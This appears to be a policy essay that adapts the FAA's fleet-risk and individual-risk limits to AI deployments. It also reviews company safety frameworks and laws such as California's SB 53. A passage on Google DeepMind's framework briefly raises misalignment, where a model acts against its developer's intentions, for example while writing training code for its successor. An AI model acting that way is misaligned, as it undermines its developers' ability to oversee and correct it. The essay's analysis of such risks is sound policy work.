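The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for both kinds of risk when a fault appears in airliners already in service. Its method dates from 2011. In March 2025 it published a revised draft for comment, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). That draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, has engineers calculate

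**fleet risk = expected faults across the fleet × chance that a fault causes a crash × deaths per crash**

**individual risk = faults per flight hour × chance that a fault causes a crash × chance that an occupant dies**

Fleet risk covers all the flying that the affected airplanes will do before they retire, assuming that the FAA doesn't order a repair. The guideline is three expected deaths, or 0.02 "weighted events" for airplanes that carry fewer than 150 people. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one weighted event, and one that kills half of them counts as half. The guideline for individual risk is a 1 in 10 million chance of death per flight hour.

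In one of the handbook's examples, a part in the passenger entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. Engineers estimate that each short circuit has a 0.5% chance of causing a crash, and that a crash kills 68% of the people on board. The fleet, which will average 335 airplanes, should fly about 8.5 million more hours, so the expected total is

**8.8 short circuits × 0.005 × 0.68 = 0.03 weighted events**

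This is above the guideline of 0.02, and the engineers conclude that the FAA should order a repair. But the risk to each occupant is 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, almost 30 times lower than the individual guideline. If the fleet had averaged fewer than about 220 airplanes, the same fault would have met both guidelines.

The individual guideline protects people who fly on rare airplanes. Five airplanes that each flew two hours a day for five years could pass the fleet test even with an individual risk ten times the guideline. Using weighted events for smaller airplanes also helps, because a limit of three expected deaths would be very lenient for them. On a 20-seat airplane, that limit would allow 0.15 weighted events, more than seven times the actual guideline.

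These calculations depend partly on judgement. The engineers assumed that one in 20 parts that burned through their case would start an uncontrollable fire. The worksheet for the same example gives one in four, which would make both risks five times as high. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) warns that an estimate can't settle a case when the estimate's range of uncertainty includes the guideline.

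### Wide use leads to repairs, not a stricter design limit

Aviation doesn't require a lower failure rate for widely used designs. Koessler and colleagues report that under US rules, failures that would prevent an airplane from flying and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. That limit is the same whether the manufacturer sells ten airplanes or a thousand. The FAA also tells its engineers not to use the fleet method to reopen a design's certification.

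Fleet size affects whether and how soon a fault needs repair. If the rate of faults is constant, a fleet twice as large reaches the guideline in half the time. But only individual risk can rule out passenger flights altogether. Airliners should not carry commercial passengers when this risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, however small the fleet.

None of these numbers is binding. The FAA's draft policy *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, which accompanies the handbook, describes the method as one of several factors in a safety decision.

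The case for prioritizing repairs by scale of use is stronger for hosted AI models than for physical machines. A developer can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, while the cost of replacing a faulty part grows with the number of machines that contain it.

### A double test for AI

A regulator could set similar limits for AI, such as 15,000 units of expected harm a day for each deployment and one unit a year for each person at risk. In the table, each user of the chatbot, the companion app and the coding agent is assumed to send 20 queries a day and bear the harm. The internal model's risk is spread over the world's 8 billion people.

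| Deployment | Total harm a day | Harm a year per person at risk | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass chatbot | 10,000 | 0.07 | Neither |
| Companion app | 5,000 | 37 | Individual |
| Coding agent | 20,000 | 1,460 | Both |
| Internal model | 1 million | 0.05 | Aggregate |

Both limits are needed, because the companion app would pass an aggregate limit and the internal model would pass an individual one. The chatbot would exceed the aggregate limit if its traffic grew by more than half, even though it would be no more dangerous to any user and would bring more benefits. Withdrawing it for that reason would be a mistake, but it would be sensible to ask the developer to look for affordable improvements, much as the FAA orders repairs. A breach of the individual limit is a better reason to stop a deployment.

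Averages can also hide the higher risk to a vulnerable group within a deployment. Under the FAA's method, when some flights are riskier than others, engineers can calculate individual risk for the riskier flights instead of the average one. An AI assessor could likewise apply the individual limit to a vulnerable group, such as people with an eating disorder, instead of to the average user. Koessler and colleagues give a comparable example from US oil and gas facilities, which have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

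Many regulators in other industries also set both individual and "societal" limits, but a societal limit usually covers the risk of one event killing many people, not the sum of separate accidents. In the US nuclear industry, the individual limit applies to people within one mile of a plant and the societal limit to the population within 50 miles. For AI, a limit on single disasters would suit the internal model better than a limit on total harm, because 100 million minor failures would not count the same as one catastrophe.

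Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues find that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. That limit would be a reasonable starting point for harms that can kill. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and companies should not set acceptable failure rates themselves, and calls for public deliberation. It points out that society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate for some of the jobs that AI is taking over, such as emergency response, because people used to do them by instinct.

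### When a few users are enough

Critics of weighting can object that the worst misuse needs only one user. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even with only a hundred customers if one was a terrorist. Anthropic's policy reflects this concern. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.2 calls for a compelling argument that a model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe caused by "individual users or small teams".

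This is a decisive objection to weighting by the number of users alone. Expected harm can account for such cases, but only through estimates of severity and probability that nobody can check. A company could exploit that uncertainty. In the four-deployment example, the developer of the internal model could move it from first place to last by arguing for a lower severity.

For catastrophic misuse, a regulator would do better to base conditions on what the model can do and who has access to it. Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same approach for now, with companies using risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards) and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

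Limiting access also has to be very effective to make a large difference. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that keeping the added cyber harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public API access. Yet even this estimate mostly reflects many small crimes, with about 73% of the modelled harm coming from the two least skilled tiers of attacker through crimes such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this share results from how they built their harm model and is not a finding.

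### Judging scale before release

A regulator can't measure use before a model has any users. The FAA faces a milder version of this problem, because fleet risk depends on how many airplanes a manufacturer will build and how long they will fly. In the entertainment-system example, the manufacturer forecasts three more years of production and a retirement age of 30 years. Airlines order airplanes years ahead, so such forecasts are much easier than predicting how popular a new chatbot will be.

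Aviation largely avoids the problem by using different tests at the design stage and in service. The design limit is a rate per flight hour, which needs no forecast of use, and fleet risk matters once the airplanes are in service. A regulator could likewise judge an AI model's capabilities and individual risk before release and then, like the EU's chemicals rules, require more evidence as use grew. For a new default model in a popular app, the regulator would count the app's existing audience from the start.

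### Burdens on large and small companies

Large developers can spread the cost of safety work over more people, which is one answer to the complaint they could make that weighting punishes success. A $1 million test costs less than a tenth of a cent per user for ChatGPT, with its 1.2 billion weekly users, and $1,000 per user for an app with 1,000 users.

The opposite complaint is that weighting shields small companies. That complaint is fair if the regulator sets only an aggregate limit, because the companion app would stay under it. An individual limit applies to companies of any size, though small ones may need cheaper ways to show that they comply, such as standard tests that a public institute has already run on the underlying model.

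Like a usage threshold, an aggregate limit would have to cover all versions of a model together, or a company could split the model into more versions to stay under it. US rules for rocket launches are a precedent for combining limits. They used to have separate limits for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast, each 30 in a million. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, mainly to simplify licensing.

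### How company safety frameworks treat scale

The largest developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks, nine of which use capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with a "High" capability. If the capability is "Critical", which means it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, the framework requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so even a model with no users outside the company needs them.

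Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly lets the company consider deployment size when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, because small or private deployments "may pose substantially less risk than large scale or public deployments". The company can also release a model to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

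This is reasonable for misuse, because a company can vet and monitor a few dozen testers, who are unlikely to include a criminal. But the framework includes almost the same statement about misalignment, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. The number of users is a poor guide to that risk. A model that ten researchers use to write training code for its successor could do more damage than one that answers homework questions for millions.

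Google DeepMind partly addresses this by treating internal use differently depending on the risk. It requires safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model externally, since it relies on background checks and access controls for its own staff. For misalignment and models that can speed up AI research, it also requires an assessment before "high-risk internal deployment". That would probably cover the internal research model in the example, even though it handles only 10,000 queries a day.

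These frameworks seldom define how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that aviation and nuclear power have numerical risk limits, while AI companies rely on capability thresholds and on marginal risk, which they measure against different baselines. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without such a definition, an outsider can't tell how much a small audience counts in a model's favour.

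California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as public release. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. But as Anterola and colleagues point out, it doesn't hold developers to a shared minimum. A company could therefore comply while giving a powerful internal model fewer checks than its public chatbot, if its framework allowed this.
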